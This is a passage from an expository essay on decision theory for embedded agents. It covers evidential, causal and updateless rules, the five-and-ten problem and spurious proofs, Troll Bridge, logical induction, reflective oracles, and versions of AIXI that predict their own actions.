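| Evidential value | 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7 | 0.2 × (−10) = −2 |
| Causal value | 0.5 × (−9) + 0.5 × 1 = −4 | 0.5 × (−10) = −5 |

The evidential agent gives up a harmless pleasure to avoid bad news about its health.

Ellery Eells's reply on behalf of evidential decision theory is known as the *tickle defence*. If the parasite influences behaviour by creating an urge to pet cats, then someone who notices the urge (the tickle) already has evidence of infection, and petting the kitten adds no more. If the urge itself puts the chance of infection at 80 percent, petting is still worth −7, but leaving the kitten alone is worth 0.8 × (−10) = −8, so the evidential agent pets the kitten.

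The defence changes what the evidential rule recommends in Newcomb's problem. The predictor presumably works from the agent's beliefs and desires as well, so an agent who knows them learns nothing further about the forecast from its own choice, and the rule now favours taking both boxes. Eells accepted this, but it removes the advantage that attracts many people to the rule. The defence also assumes considerable self-knowledge. The Encyclopedia notes that evidential and causal agents may still choose differently if they do not know what they want, or if the predictor understands their decision-making better than they do. An embedded agent can't hold a complete model of itself, so it could easily be in that position.

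Yudkowsky and Soares consider the lesion problem unfair to evidential agents, since in a population of such agents nobody would smoke and the correlation would disappear. They rely instead on a blackmail case. A homeowner hears a rumour of termites that would cause $1,000,000 in damage. A perfect predictor, known to be honest, finds out whether the rumour is true and sends a letter asking for $1,000 only if either there are no termites and the homeowner will pay, or there are termites and the homeowner won't pay. Once the letter has arrived, paying means that the house has no termites, and refusing means that it does. The evidential homeowner compares a loss of $1,000 with a loss of $1,000,000 and pays, even though paying has no effect on whether there are termites. If 1 percent of houses have termites, homeowners who would pay lose $10,990 on average, compared with $10,000 for those who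 would refuse. Self-knowledge does not help the evidential homeowner, because the correlation between paying and having no termites comes from the letter's conditions and not from an urge the homeowner might notice beforehand.

### Bets that a causal agent is sure to lose

Defenders of the causal rule can accept its answer to Newcomb's problem because many people share their intuition about the case. The philosopher Arif Ahmed has looked for cases in which the rule's advice seems plainly wrong. In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, a woman called Suzie believes that the distant past and the laws of nature together determine everything she does, but that she is still free. She must choose between two bets on P, the proposition that the state of the world ten million years ago, together with the laws, determines that she will now take Bet 2.

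| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | wins $1 | loses $10 |

If Suzie takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins a dollar. If she takes Bet 1, P is false and she loses a dollar. But she has no influence over the distant past, so the causal formula gives P the same probability under both bets. Bet 1 pays $9 more than Bet 2 if P is true and loses $9 less if P is false, so the causal rule recommends a bet she is certain to lose.

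Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, answers cases of this kind partly by pointing out that the laws act as predictors. On that view, Suzie's choice resembles Newcomb's problem with an infallible predictor, and causal theorists already hold that perfect accuracy makes no difference. Their position is consistent but harder to accept here, because with a fallible predictor some people who take both boxes do leave with $1,001,000, whereas Suzie does not win the $10 in any situation she believes possible. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, takes Newcomb's problem to support the causal rule and Ahmed's cases to support the evidential one, and proposes a new rule to fit both.

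Another of Ahmed's cases, which the blog post *Dicing with death* retells, adds a coin to the story of the man choosing between Damascus and Aleppo. Death now predicts the man's own choices perfectly, but for a small fee he can let a truly random coin choose the city. This gives him an even chance of survival, whereas he is certain to die if he chooses for himself. Suppose his life is worth $1,000,000 and the coin costs $1. If he thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, the causal formula values each city at $500,000, because it assumes that his choice doesn't affect where Death is. The coin is worth $499,999 after the fee, so he declines it. If he thinks one city is more dangerous, the other is worth more than $500,000 to him, and he still declines. He knows that Death will be wherever he goes without the coin, but his calculation doesn't use that knowledge. *Cheating Death in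 Damascus* concludes that causal theorists consider too few kinds of dependence, and argues for functional decision theory on that basis.

### Choosing a policy before the observation

So far the agents have compared single actions using whatever they know at the time. An agent can also compare whole policies using only what it knew beforehand. The two methods may disagree even in a simple card game, as in an example from Demski and Garrabrant. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob does best by being honest, and he is good at working out how Alice thinks.

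Suppose Alice draws a low card. If she shows it, Bob says 0 and she loses nothing. If she hides it, and Bob knows that she always hides her cards, he says one half and she loses 25 cents. Once she has drawn the low card, showing it is clearly better. But if her policy is to show low cards, Bob can infer that a hidden card is high, and she loses a dollar whenever she draws one. Before the draw, that policy has an expected loss of 50 cents, against 25 cents for always hiding. An agent that chooses actions one at a time therefore shows the low card, while an agent that sticks to the best advance policy hides it.

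*Updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, turns this into a general rule. It selects a policy π by

EU(π) = Σ P(o | π) · U(o)

where P is the agent's probability before any observation, and then has the agent do whatever the best policy prescribes for what it sees. Yudkowsky and Soares say that they too prefer a version of their rule that ranges over policies. This approach also deals with the termite letter. A homeowner who compares policies before any letter arrives, and for whom being a payer is no evidence about termites, is comparing expected losses of $10,990 and $10,000, and decides to refuse.

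The drawback is that the agent sometimes knowingly does worse in the situation it is actually in. Alice, holding the low card, gives up 25 cents to benefit a version of herself who drew the high card. The agent could lose far more in a case called Bomb, which the forum post *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* restates. The last person in the universe can take the left-hand box for free or pay a fee to take the right-hand one. They can see a live bomb in the left-hand box. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion times put it there because she expected them to take the right-hand box. Functional decision theory recommends the left-hand box, since people with that policy almost always find it empty and save the fee. Most people who would follow the advance policy in the card game will hesitate here, although the argument has the same structure. Schwarz makes a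 similar objection about blackmail, that someone who has already received a threat and could end it for $1 gains nothing from the thought that a person who never pays would probably not have been threatened.

### What if the procedure had a different output?

The most serious difficulty for functional decision theory is that its formula requires the agent to suppose that a mathematical truth is false. A decision procedure is a mathematical function, so if it returns "one box" for a given input, it does so necessarily. To evaluate taking both boxes, the agent must suppose that the function returns something else. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, observes that in ordinary logic anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If the functional rule recommended both boxes, the opaque box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars. He adds that nobody has explained which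 other facts to hold fixed, such as whether a procedure that answered this problem differently would also answer other problems differently.

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no satisfactory account of such suppositions, and that no one knows how to infer from observation which things depend on a decision procedure in the way their graph requires. They regard this as a technical gap. Mathematicians reason sensibly about what would follow from conjectures that may turn out to be false, and people can sometimes notice when others are predicting them and take it into account. Their agent also only needs to answer narrow questions, such as how a particular forecast would change.

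Schwarz suggests that the agent could avoid the problem by supposing that it is the kind of agent who takes both boxes, which is an ordinary possibility. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a related proposal, in which the agent imagines using a different decision function. They object that the predictor has studied the actual function. For her forecast to match the imagined choice, the agent would have to imagine that everyone who predicts its actual function makes the predictions appropriate to the other one, which brings back the original problem. In simple cases, such as Newcomb's problem above, whoever sets up the example can draw the arrows by hand, but an agent in an unfamiliar world would have to find them itself.

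### Rules for a series of choices

Real agents make many decisions, and each one changes what they know before the next. Everitt and colleagues extended the causal and evidential rules to this setting. Let h be the history of actions and observations so far, a the next action and e the observation that follows it. In every version, the value of an action is

V(h, a) = Σ P(e | …) · [u(e) + V(h, a, e)]

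where u(e) is the immediate reward and the last term is the value of continuing with the agent's policy from there. The versions differ in what replaces the dots:

- *Action-evidential*: the history and the next action, P(e | h, a).
- *Policy-evidential*: the history, the next action and everything the policy prescribes for later, P(e | h, a, π).
- *Causal*: the history and an intervention that sets the next action, P(e | h, do(a)).

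There is only one causal version. Everitt and colleagues proved that intervening on the whole future policy gives the same probabilities for the next observation as intervening on the next action alone. An intervention cuts the action off from the hidden state, so later interventions supply no evidence about that state, and their effects come too late to influence the next observation. All three kinds of agent, however, treat their past actions as evidence about the hidden state.

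All three must also choose a plan that they will still want to follow later. This matters when an agent facing Newcomb's problem can look into the opaque box before choosing. Once an evidential agent has seen the contents, its choice gives it no further evidence about them, so it takes both boxes. An action-evidential agent expects $501,000 if it looks and $990,000 if it doesn't, so it would pay up to $489,000 to keep the box shut. A policy-evidential agent expects $990,000 from the plan of looking and then taking one box, but rejects the plan because it would not follow through. An updateless agent would follow through, so it has no reason to avoid looking. Causal agents are indifferent to looking, but they will pay to change what the predictor expects. If a contract costs $300,000, fines them $2,000 for taking both boxes, and takes effect before the prediction, they will sign it because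 they expect $700,000 with it and $501,000 without it.

The two evidential rules lead to different choices in a longer version of the kitten problem. The agent can see a doctor who removes the parasite, but the visit lowers its utility by 4. An agent that stays away will certainly meet a kitten if it is healthy, but has only a 0.2 probability of meeting one if it is infected, and it plans to leave any kitten alone. An action-evidential agent values staying away at about −4.3, so it goes. A policy-evidential agent already treats its plan to leave kittens alone as evidence that it is healthy. Everitt and colleagues calculate that it values staying away at about −3.5, so it doesn't go.

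That figure depends on a detail of their model. Their formula conditions on the actions the agent takes in each possible history. These include a meaningless second action in the history where no kitten appears, which they give a probability of one half. Without that action, the value would be about −5.1, and both agents would see the doctor. If the agent instead conditions on how it would treat any kitten it met, which is closer to the idea behind the rule, the value is −2, and the policy-evidential agent stays at home with more confidence than in the original. The agent's choice can therefore depend on exactly what it means to treat its own policy as evidence.

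### Why embedded-agent theories lean towards the evidential rule

Everitt and colleagues concluded that neither family is the final answer, since causal agents lose money to predictors and evidential agents refuse to pet kittens. More recent work still starts from the evidential rule, for a practical reason. The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* learn one predictive model of both their observations and their own actions, so they can read P(o | a) directly from it. A causal agent would also need to know which correlations are causal, and its choices can change when a modeller moves some uncertainty from the hidden state into chance events. A functional agent would need a graph of logical dependence that nobody yet knows how to construct. The evidential rule also lets an agent use its similarity to others, as in the dilemma with the near-copy.

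Demski and Garrabrant see more promise in updateless decision theory, because it does well both against predictors and in the card game. But it requires an earlier self that could foresee every situation, and an agent smaller than its world will keep thinking of possibilities that its earlier self never considered.

The evidential rule also has a problem. P(o | a) is defined only if the agent's probability for a is above zero, and Everitt and colleagues assume that it always is. But an agent that predicts itself well may become certain that it won't take some action, and the formula then leaves that action's value undefined.

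## Reasoning about actions the agent knows it will not take

When an agent is certain that it won't take an action, the evidential formula divides zero by zero, so the agent has no value for that action to compare with the values of its other options.

An embedded agent can become this certain just by reasoning well. Standard probability theory gives probability 1 to every logical truth, so, as Demski and Garrabrant point out, an ideal Bayesian agent that knows its own source code should also know its action. The causal formula avoids dividing by the action's probability because it sets the action through an intervention. However, Soares and Fallenstein object in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* that someone must first draw a graph in which the action is a single node, whereas an accurate model of the agent would contain many transistors or neurons.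 The functional rule requires a *counterpossible*, a counterfactual whose condition is logically impossible.

A theorist can also add a rule that fills in the missing values, such as the "conditional completion" in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, which covers actions with zero probability. The laws of probability don't determine which values the rule should assign, because any value is consistent with the agent's other beliefs. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) has the same problem in its design for a "Scientist AI". The design lets people ask what would happen if the AI's answer had no influence on the world, for example because someone deleted it immediately. If that supposition contradicts the training data, any probability could appear valid. The proposed safeguard is a second copy of the AI that checks whether revealing the answer might cause harm.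 This check could prevent some of the damage from a bad answer, but it doesn't correct the answer.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that reasons by proof can end up with something worse than an undefined value, namely a definite value that is badly misleading. In the *five-and-ten problem*, an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about getting more money. Demski and Garrabrant write the agent and its universe as two short programs, which in plain words are:

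```
Agent A
1. Search for a long time for proofs of sentences of the form
   "if A returns 5 then U returns x, and
    if A returns 10 then U returns y",
   where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.
2. If the search finds a proof with x greater than y, return 5.
3. Otherwise, return 10.
```

Universe U
1. If A returns 10, return 10.
2. If A returns 5, return 5.
```

Each program can refer to the other's code through quining, a standard programming technique. The universe pays the agent the amount it chooses. Line 1 of the agent's program searches for a proof that compares the two actions, line 2 takes the $5 if the proof shows that it is better, and line 3 takes the $10 otherwise. If the search is long enough, the agent returns 5, even though the $10 is better and one would expect the search to find nothing and the agent to return 10.

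The explanation depends on two facts about logic. The first is that in formal logic "if p then q" is true whenever p is false. If the agent in fact takes the $5, the sentence "if A returns 10 then U returns 0" is true, simply because A doesn't return 10. The second is *Löb's theorem*. If □P means that P is provable in some fixed system, such as the standard axioms of arithmetic, the theorem is

□(□P → P) → □P

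In words, if the system can prove that P is true if it is provable, then it can prove P. An essay in the review Inference explains why this is surprising. If the axioms are sound, anything provable is true, so "if P is provable, then P" holds for every sentence P. Yet the system can prove this implication only when it can also prove P itself.

Now let P be the sentence "if A returns 5 then U returns 5, and if A returns 10 then U returns 0". The argument has five steps:

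1. Suppose that P has a proof, and that the search is long enough to reach it.
2. The agent finds this proof, or another one with x greater than y, and returns 5.
3. The universe then returns 5, so the first half of P is true. The second half is true because A doesn't return 10.
4. A proof of P would therefore make P true. Steps 1 to 3 use only the code of the two programs, so the system can prove this itself.
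5. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove P. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*. The proof is valid, and P is true. The agent goes wrong by treating "if A returns 10 then U returns 0" as information about what would happen if it took the $10. More generally, a *spurious counterfactual* makes an action look bad, so the agent avoids it and may never get the evidence that would correct the mistake.

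The agent's choice would also mislead an observer trying to infer its goal. Suppose the observer models the agent as noisily rational with β = 1, and starts with even odds on whether the agent values the $5 and $10 bills at 5 and 10 or at 10 and 5. After seeing the agent take the $5 once, the observer is 99.3 percent confident that it prefers less money.

### Changing the proof search

Limiting the agent's proof search does not solve the problem, because a version of Löb's theorem also holds for reasoners with limited resources, as Critch (2016) proved in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. If the limit is so tight that the agent finds no proof, it gets the $10 only because the programmer made that the default. Critch's theorem also allows programs that can write proofs about each other to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, where a self-fulfilling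 proof is good for both players.

Demski and Garrabrant admit that their program is slightly rigged, since finding a proof can only make it take the $5. A fairer agent would look for any proof of what the two actions yield, shortest first, and then take the better action. It takes the $10 in the simple universe, where the proof of the true payoffs is very short. The forum post *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* describes how this can go wrong. Suppose the universe runs a long computation before it pays out the larger sum. A proof of the true payoffs has to follow that computation to the end, but a spurious proof may be much shorter because it relies on the agent never taking that branch and can skip the computation.

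The same post describes an agent that receives a proof from another program, checks that it is valid, and acts on it. The other program can search for a spurious proof that the worse action is best, and Löb's theorem guarantees that one exists. Whoever supplies the proofs can therefore make the agent take the worse action using only valid proofs.

Soares and Fallenstein discuss a search that avoids this trap when the agent evaluates its own options. The agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and takes the first action that provably leads to the outcome under consideration. In the five-and-ten problem, it first looks for an action that yields $10. If arithmetic could prove "if A returns 5 then U returns 10", the agent would take the $5 and receive $5, so arithmetic would have proved something false. Assuming that arithmetic proves only truths, the agent instead finds the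 proof that taking the $10 yields $10, and takes the $10.

This method has serious limitations. It has to determine whether a proof exists, which no algorithm can do in general, and it needs a proof of what each good action leads to, which is seldom available in a world with chance events. It can also fail when applied to other programs. If a program always chooses "low", the search can prove that it doesn't choose "medium". It can then prove that choosing "medium" would lead to the best possible outcome, and may recommend "medium".

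### Refusing to be certain

A more direct repair is the *chicken rule*, which makes the agent immediately take any action it proves it won't take. An agent with consistent logic will never find such a proof, because it could then also prove, by working through its own program, that it does take the action. The rule blocks the spurious argument at step 3. To prove that A doesn't return 10, the system would have to prove that the chicken rule won't apply, which amounts to proving its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind can't do that. The rule's drawback is that if the agent's reasoning contains a contradiction, the agent may do something it has every reason to avoid.

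The agent can also keep the probability of every action above zero by sometimes acting at random, which Demski and Garrabrant call *epsilon-exploration*. If it chooses a bill at random in 2 percent of rounds, it takes the $5 by chance in 1 percent of them and loses an average of 5 cents per round. In return, it repeatedly sees that taking the $10 yields $10. It must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat those rounds as a special case and learn nothing about ordinary ones.

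Exploration can't help much with a decision that comes up only once, and it can mislead an agent whose behavior others predict. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its code. Stealing during a random exploration might benefit the agent, because the interviewer can't foresee it or sees no point in punishing a one-off. An agent that stole routinely would not get the job. The agent therefore can't learn from unpredictable thefts what would happen if it stole predictably.

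### Putting prices on unproved statements

Some of the trouble comes from assuming that the agent knows everything its knowledge implies. A real reasoner can know a program without knowing its output, just as someone can know how to compute π without knowing whether its 87,653rd digit is a 7. Ordinary probability theory cannot represent this kind of uncertainty. If the digit is a 7, this follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2.

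Logical induction assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains it as a stock market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, and its price on a given day is the reasoner's probability for the statement that day. A theorem prover slowly adds to the list of settled statements. Traders buy and sell at the current prices using efficient strategies, whose computing time on day n grows no faster than a polynomial in n. The prices are acceptable if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

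Suppose the reasoner always priced the statement "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 5 cents. If there is no efficient way to predict the digits, about one such share in ten pays out. A trader could buy every share, receive 10 cents on average and get richer without limit, so the price has to approach 10 cents. For the same reason, if an efficient program can generate a series of theorems, their prices approach $1, often well before the prover reaches them.

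*Logical Induction* (2016) gives an algorithm for finding acceptable prices. The algorithm simulates the efficient traders, gives them budgets and combines them into a single trader. On day n it sets prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whichever statements turn out to be true. The combined trader's total gain therefore never exceeds a dollar, and no individual trader can make unlimited profits.

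The method also handles self-reference. Consider the statement "today's price of this statement is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, a share is worth a dollar; otherwise it is worth nothing. Garrabrant and colleagues report that the price converges to 50 cents, so the reasoner ends up unsure whether the price will be below 50 cents.

An agent that uses logical induction can know its own program and still give each action a positive probability until it has worked out what it will do. This avoids division by zero before that point, but the values the agent calculates for those actions may still be poor. Garrabrant and colleagues say it is unclear whether their reasoners have good beliefs about counterpossibles, and *Logical Induction* offers no guarantee about what a reasoner believes if it supposes that a proved theorem, such as Fermat's Last Theorem, is false.

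The market analogy helps explain why. The probability of getting $10, given that the agent takes the $10 bill, is the price of "takes it and gets $10" divided by the price of "takes it". If the agent never takes the bill, both shares end up worthless, so a trader has little to gain by correcting the ratio. When both prices are about a tenth of a cent, an error of a tenth of a cent can move the ratio from 1 to 0.

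### Supposing a different program or policy

The agent could consider a different program instead of supposing that its own program returns something else. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* proposes that the agent imagine one altered copy of itself for each action, identical except that the copy takes that action as soon as this decision comes up. The agent then tries to prove which copy does best. The copy that takes the $10 gets $10, and this doesn't contradict anything the agent knows about its unaltered program. However, a predictor has studied the original program and not the copy, a weakness that Yudkowsky and Soares saw in a similar proposal.

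Choosing a whole policy, as updateless decision theory does, helps when the agent's certainty comes from something it has observed. Suppose a reliable predictor announces that the agent will take the $5. An agent that accepts the forecast assigns zero probability to taking the $10. An agent that compares policies as if it had not yet heard the announcement can consider taking the $10 whatever the predictor says. It will realise that a reliable predictor would never make that announcement to an agent with this policy. The agent's policy therefore determines which announcements can be accurate, though the predictor can steer the agent by choosing what to tell it.

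Choosing a policy instead of an action doesn't help when the agent is certain of its action because of its own code, since the code fixes the policy too. To evaluate a different policy, the agent must again suppose that a mathematical truth is false. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) treats policy selection and logical counterfactuals as separate ideas, and leaves the second unsolved.

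### Troll Bridge

The chicken rule looks cheap, because an agent with consistent logic never has to act on it. Sam Eisenstat's *Troll Bridge* problem shows that the rule can do harm anyway. An agent can cross a bridge or stay where it is. Crossing safely is worth 10, staying is worth 0, and being on the bridge when it blows up is worth −10. A troll blows up the bridge if, and only if, the agent crosses for a bad reason. The agent is certain of everything it can prove, and it follows three rules:

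1. If the probability of crossing is zero, cross.
2. If the probability of staying is zero, stay.
3. Otherwise, take the action with the higher expected utility, and stay if there is a tie.

The troll counts only rule 1 as a bad reason. If the agent's logic is consistent and it gives zero probability only to what it can refute, rule 1 never applies and the troll never blows up the bridge. Let Q be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". Suppose Q is provable and the agent crosses. The agent is certain of Q, so it expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying, and rule 3 can't lead it to cross. It must be crossing because of rule 1, so the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. This shows that if Q is provable, then Q is true, so Q is provable by Löb's theorem. The agent is therefore certain that it would get −10 from crossing, and it stays.

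A sensible agent would weigh the risk. If it assigned a 1 percent chance to its own logic being inconsistent, the expected value of crossing would be about 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−10) = 9.8. The agent in the example would refuse to cross even if the explosion meant losing only a millionth of a unit, because it is certain that crossing would lead to the explosion.

Forced exploration doesn't help if the troll also counts a random crossing as a bad reason, since almost the same proof works. An agent that combines exploration with logical induction may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, and then refuse to cross once it finds the proof.

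One could object that the problem is unfair, since the troll punishes the agent's reasons and not just its action. One could also defend the agent's reasoning, since an observer who knew that Q was provable and saw the agent start across the bridge would be right to suspect its logic. But sound evidence for an observer may be a poor basis for the agent's own choice. The evidential agent that refused to pet the kitten made a similar mistake.

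The agent would cross if it evaluated crossing without considering what crossing implies about its own logic. But it would then have to expect 10 from crossing while accepting a proof that crossing leads to −10. It is hard to say when an agent's expectations about an action may legitimately differ from what it can prove about that action, since an agent that ignored proofs whenever it liked would make worse mistakes elsewhere.

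### Doubts about one's own source code

A natural objection is that no physical agent could be in this position. It can't be completely sure which program it is running, or that its hardware will run the program correctly, so it should give every action some probability. Demski and Garrabrant give two replies. First, the spurious argument often still works conditionally. An agent that is 95 percent sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still have the usual trouble when it reasons on the assumption that it does. Second, a small probability gives an action a definite value but not necessarily a reasonable one. Suppose an agent almost always takes the path on the left. It believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, and it expects a damaged agent to do badly in many other ways. The agent is reasoning badly if it keeps going left for that reason.

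How much the objection achieves therefore depends on what the agent believes about the unlikely cases. Uncertainty about its own code helps the agent only if it can imagine taking the unlikely action for a good reason. Suppose it is 95 percent sure that it runs a program that takes the $5, and that in the other 5 percent of cases it takes the $10. If it takes the $10, it must be in that 5 percent. If a fifth of those cases involve a sound program that keeps the money, and the rest involve a malfunction that loses it, taking the $10 is worth 0.2 × 10 = $2 and the agent prefers the $5. If sound programs make up more than half, taking the $10 is worth more than $5 and the agent takes it.

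The objection does show that the formal proofs poorly predict how machines will fail, but Demski and Garrabrant don't offer them as predictions. Their concern is that even in a fully known world, where the agent only has to pick the larger sum, it is unclear what it means to compare actions. People manage it easily. Someone who knows they will take the $10 may find it absurd to imagine taking the $5 ("I'd have to be blind!"), but this does no harm because taking the $5 is the worse action. The formal agent has the same difficulty imagining the better action. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the problem looks easy from outside because whoever writes it down has already divided the world into an agent and an environment with a gap where the agent goes, which is the viewpoint of an agent separate from its world.

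An agent can become nearly certain of its own actions by learning to predict them from experience, even without access to its source code. The most direct way to embed AIXI is to have it predict its actions and observations by the same rules. According to Wyeth and Hutter, researchers usually assumed without proof that this would fail, and had not analysed it in detail. The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also predict themselves. If the true world is among the hypotheses they consider, their predictions converge to the truth and their policies become nearly optimal according to their own beliefs. But an agent never observes the results of actions it doesn't take, so it can keep false beliefs about them even when it correctly predicts everything that happens.

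## Building a world model that includes the agent

An agent that predicts itself needs a world model that it is part of. The model must describe the agent without contradiction, even though the agent will use that description to decide what to do. The model must also fit inside the agent, which is smaller than the world.

A program can easily describe itself, since quining lets it contain its own code. Problems arise when it uses a forecast of its output to choose that output, as Bob does when he defies every prediction he hears. An agent that tried to get the forecast by simulating itself would also have to simulate that simulation, and so on forever.

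The second demand follows from counting possible states. An agent with n bits of memory can be in 2ⁿ different states. A world containing only this agent and one light switch can be in 2ⁿ⁺¹ states, so the agent can't have a separate memory state for each state of the world, and its model has to leave something out. Most formal theories meet the first demand by giving the agent unlimited computing power, which leaves the second unaddressed.

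### What a Bayesian agent loses without a grain of truth

A Bayesian agent has a *grain of truth* if it gives the true world a prior probability above zero. The guarantees of Bayesian learning depend on this condition. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that such an agent's predictions converge to the true probabilities, even for the distant future and even if the world keeps changing. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* cites a bound of −log₂ w bits on the agent's total expected prediction error, where w is the prior probability of the true world. If w is 1/8, that error is at most 3 bits over the agent's whole life.

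Without a grain of truth, more evidence can make the agent more certain of something false. Suppose the walker's sister now ignores what the walker packs and leaves a spare umbrella in the car at random on 30 percent of mornings. The walker checks the car every day but considers only two hypotheses, a 5 percent chance of a spare and a 50 percent chance. After 100 days with 30 spares, the evidence favours 50 percent by about 30 billion to one. The rain-averse walker then values leaving the umbrella at home at 0.6 × 0.5 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.5, more than the 5 for taking it, and leaves it. At the true rate of 30 percent, leaving it is worth only 4.9, so the walker keeps making the same small mistake.

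The walker could repair this by considering more percentages, but the repair is much harder if the world contains another agent that is also learning. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer raised the problem in 1993 for two players of a repeated game. Each player has beliefs about which strategy on a list the other is using, and plays the best response to those beliefs. But the first player's best response may be missing from the second player's list. If the second player adds it, her beliefs and her own best response change, and her new best response may be missing from the first player's list. The lists need to contain the best responses that the players compute from them.

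Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) point out a trivial solution in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. In a *Nash equilibrium*, each player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies, so each player's list could contain just the strategy that the other player uses in one such equilibrium. The players would then have nothing to learn. For richer lists, game theorists mostly proved impossibility results. AIXI has the same problem, because its hypotheses leave out any world that contains a second AIXI.

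### Reflective oracles in a matching game

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The matcher wins if the choices are the same, and the dodger wins if they differ. Suppose both players are programs that predict each other's choice and respond as well as they can. If the matcher predicts heads, it plays heads. A dodger that predicts this correctly plays tails, which makes the matcher's prediction wrong. The same happens if the matcher predicts tails, so the two programs' definite predictions can't both be correct.

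Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano resolved this in 2015 with a *reflective oracle*. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program could answer by itself. This one receives a program, which may consult the same oracle while it runs, and a number p. It answers yes if the program outputs 1 with a probability above p, and no if the probability is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any chance of a yes, as long as that chance is the same whenever it receives the same program and number.

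Let 1 stand for heads. The matcher asks whether the dodger plays heads with a probability above one half, and plays heads after a yes and tails after a no. The dodger asks the same question about the matcher, and plays tails after a yes and heads after a no. The oracle's answers then follow from its rules:

1. Suppose the oracle always answers yes about the dodger. The matcher always plays heads, so the oracle must answer yes about the matcher, and the dodger always plays tails. The first answer was wrong.
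2. Suppose the oracle always answers no about the dodger. The matcher always plays tails, so the oracle must answer no about the matcher, and the dodger always plays heads. The first answer was wrong again.
3. The oracle must therefore answer at random about the dodger. It may do so only if the dodger plays heads with a probability of exactly one half.
4. The dodger does that only if the oracle's answers about the matcher are also random, with even chances. This is allowed only if the matcher plays heads with a probability of exactly one half.
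5. The matcher does that if the answers about the dodger have even chances too, and now every answer obeys the rules.

Both players end up tossing a fair coin, which is the game's only Nash equilibrium. Wyeth and colleagues find it surprising that their Bayesian players reach such equilibria, since Bayesian reasoning doesn't require players to randomise. In this game, the oracle supplies the randomness where a definite answer would contradict itself. The same thing happens when a single program queries the oracle about whether it will probably output 1 and then does the opposite. Logical induction dealt with self-reference similarly by pricing a statement about its own price at 50 cents.

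Fallenstein and colleagues proved that some oracle can answer all such questions consistently. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) used this oracle to build a list of hypotheses that includes the agents who use the list. The hypotheses are all the environments that a program with access to the oracle can generate. Such a program can also compute the best policy for an agent with these hypotheses, so the list includes environments that contain other agents of equal power.

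Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote that paper, say that it did not fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. Its agents used *Thompson sampling*, drawing one hypothesis at random from their current beliefs and acting for a while as if it were true. The newer proof shows that ordinary Bayesian players who know the game and play it repeatedly converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium. Players who don't know the game still need Thompson sampling to converge.

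### Putting AIXI inside its world

Giving AIXI this larger list of hypotheses produces *reflective AIXI*. It plans as AIXI does and can learn about worlds that contain other agents as capable as itself. Wyeth and Hutter consider it an excellent and perhaps underrated approach to embeddedness, but with the serious limitation that it still has unlimited computing power. It is therefore unclear how the agent would evaluate a chance to improve its own program. Its hypotheses also describe only what lies outside it, so in that respect it is still separate from its world.

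In 2012, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went furthest in treating the agent as part of its world. In the most extreme version of their *space-time embedded intelligence*, a machine computes the whole world on a tape, and the agent is just some of the bits on that tape. The rest of the computation can change those bits. Wyeth and Hutter think this captures every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little.

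*Self-AIXI*, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, has beliefs about its own policy as well as its environment. It looks only one step ahead and values what comes after by predicting its own actions. Once it has learned to expect that its later self also looks one step ahead, its plans effectively reach two steps, then three, and so on. Catt and colleagues showed that its behaviour approaches AIXI's under certain assumptions. One is that the policies Self-AIXI considers include its own. They left this open, but reflective oracles can guarantee it. Another is that the gap between the agent's predicted behaviour and the best possible behaviour is never much larger after an unusual action than after its usual ones. They expected this to hold for all reasonable sets of hypotheses, but *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that it can fail for priors that favour short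 programs. For any fixed number of steps that the agent looks ahead, there is a computable environment, and a programming language for measuring program length, for which the agent never settles on the best response to its own beliefs.

Self-AIXI keeps its two sets of beliefs apart, so it learns nothing about the environment from its own actions. Wyeth and Hutter's *joint AIXI* has one set of beliefs, a mixture of programs weighted by simplicity. It uses this mixture to predict both actions and percepts as a single alternating sequence (a *percept* is an observation together with a reward), and it chooses its actions by the evidential rule.

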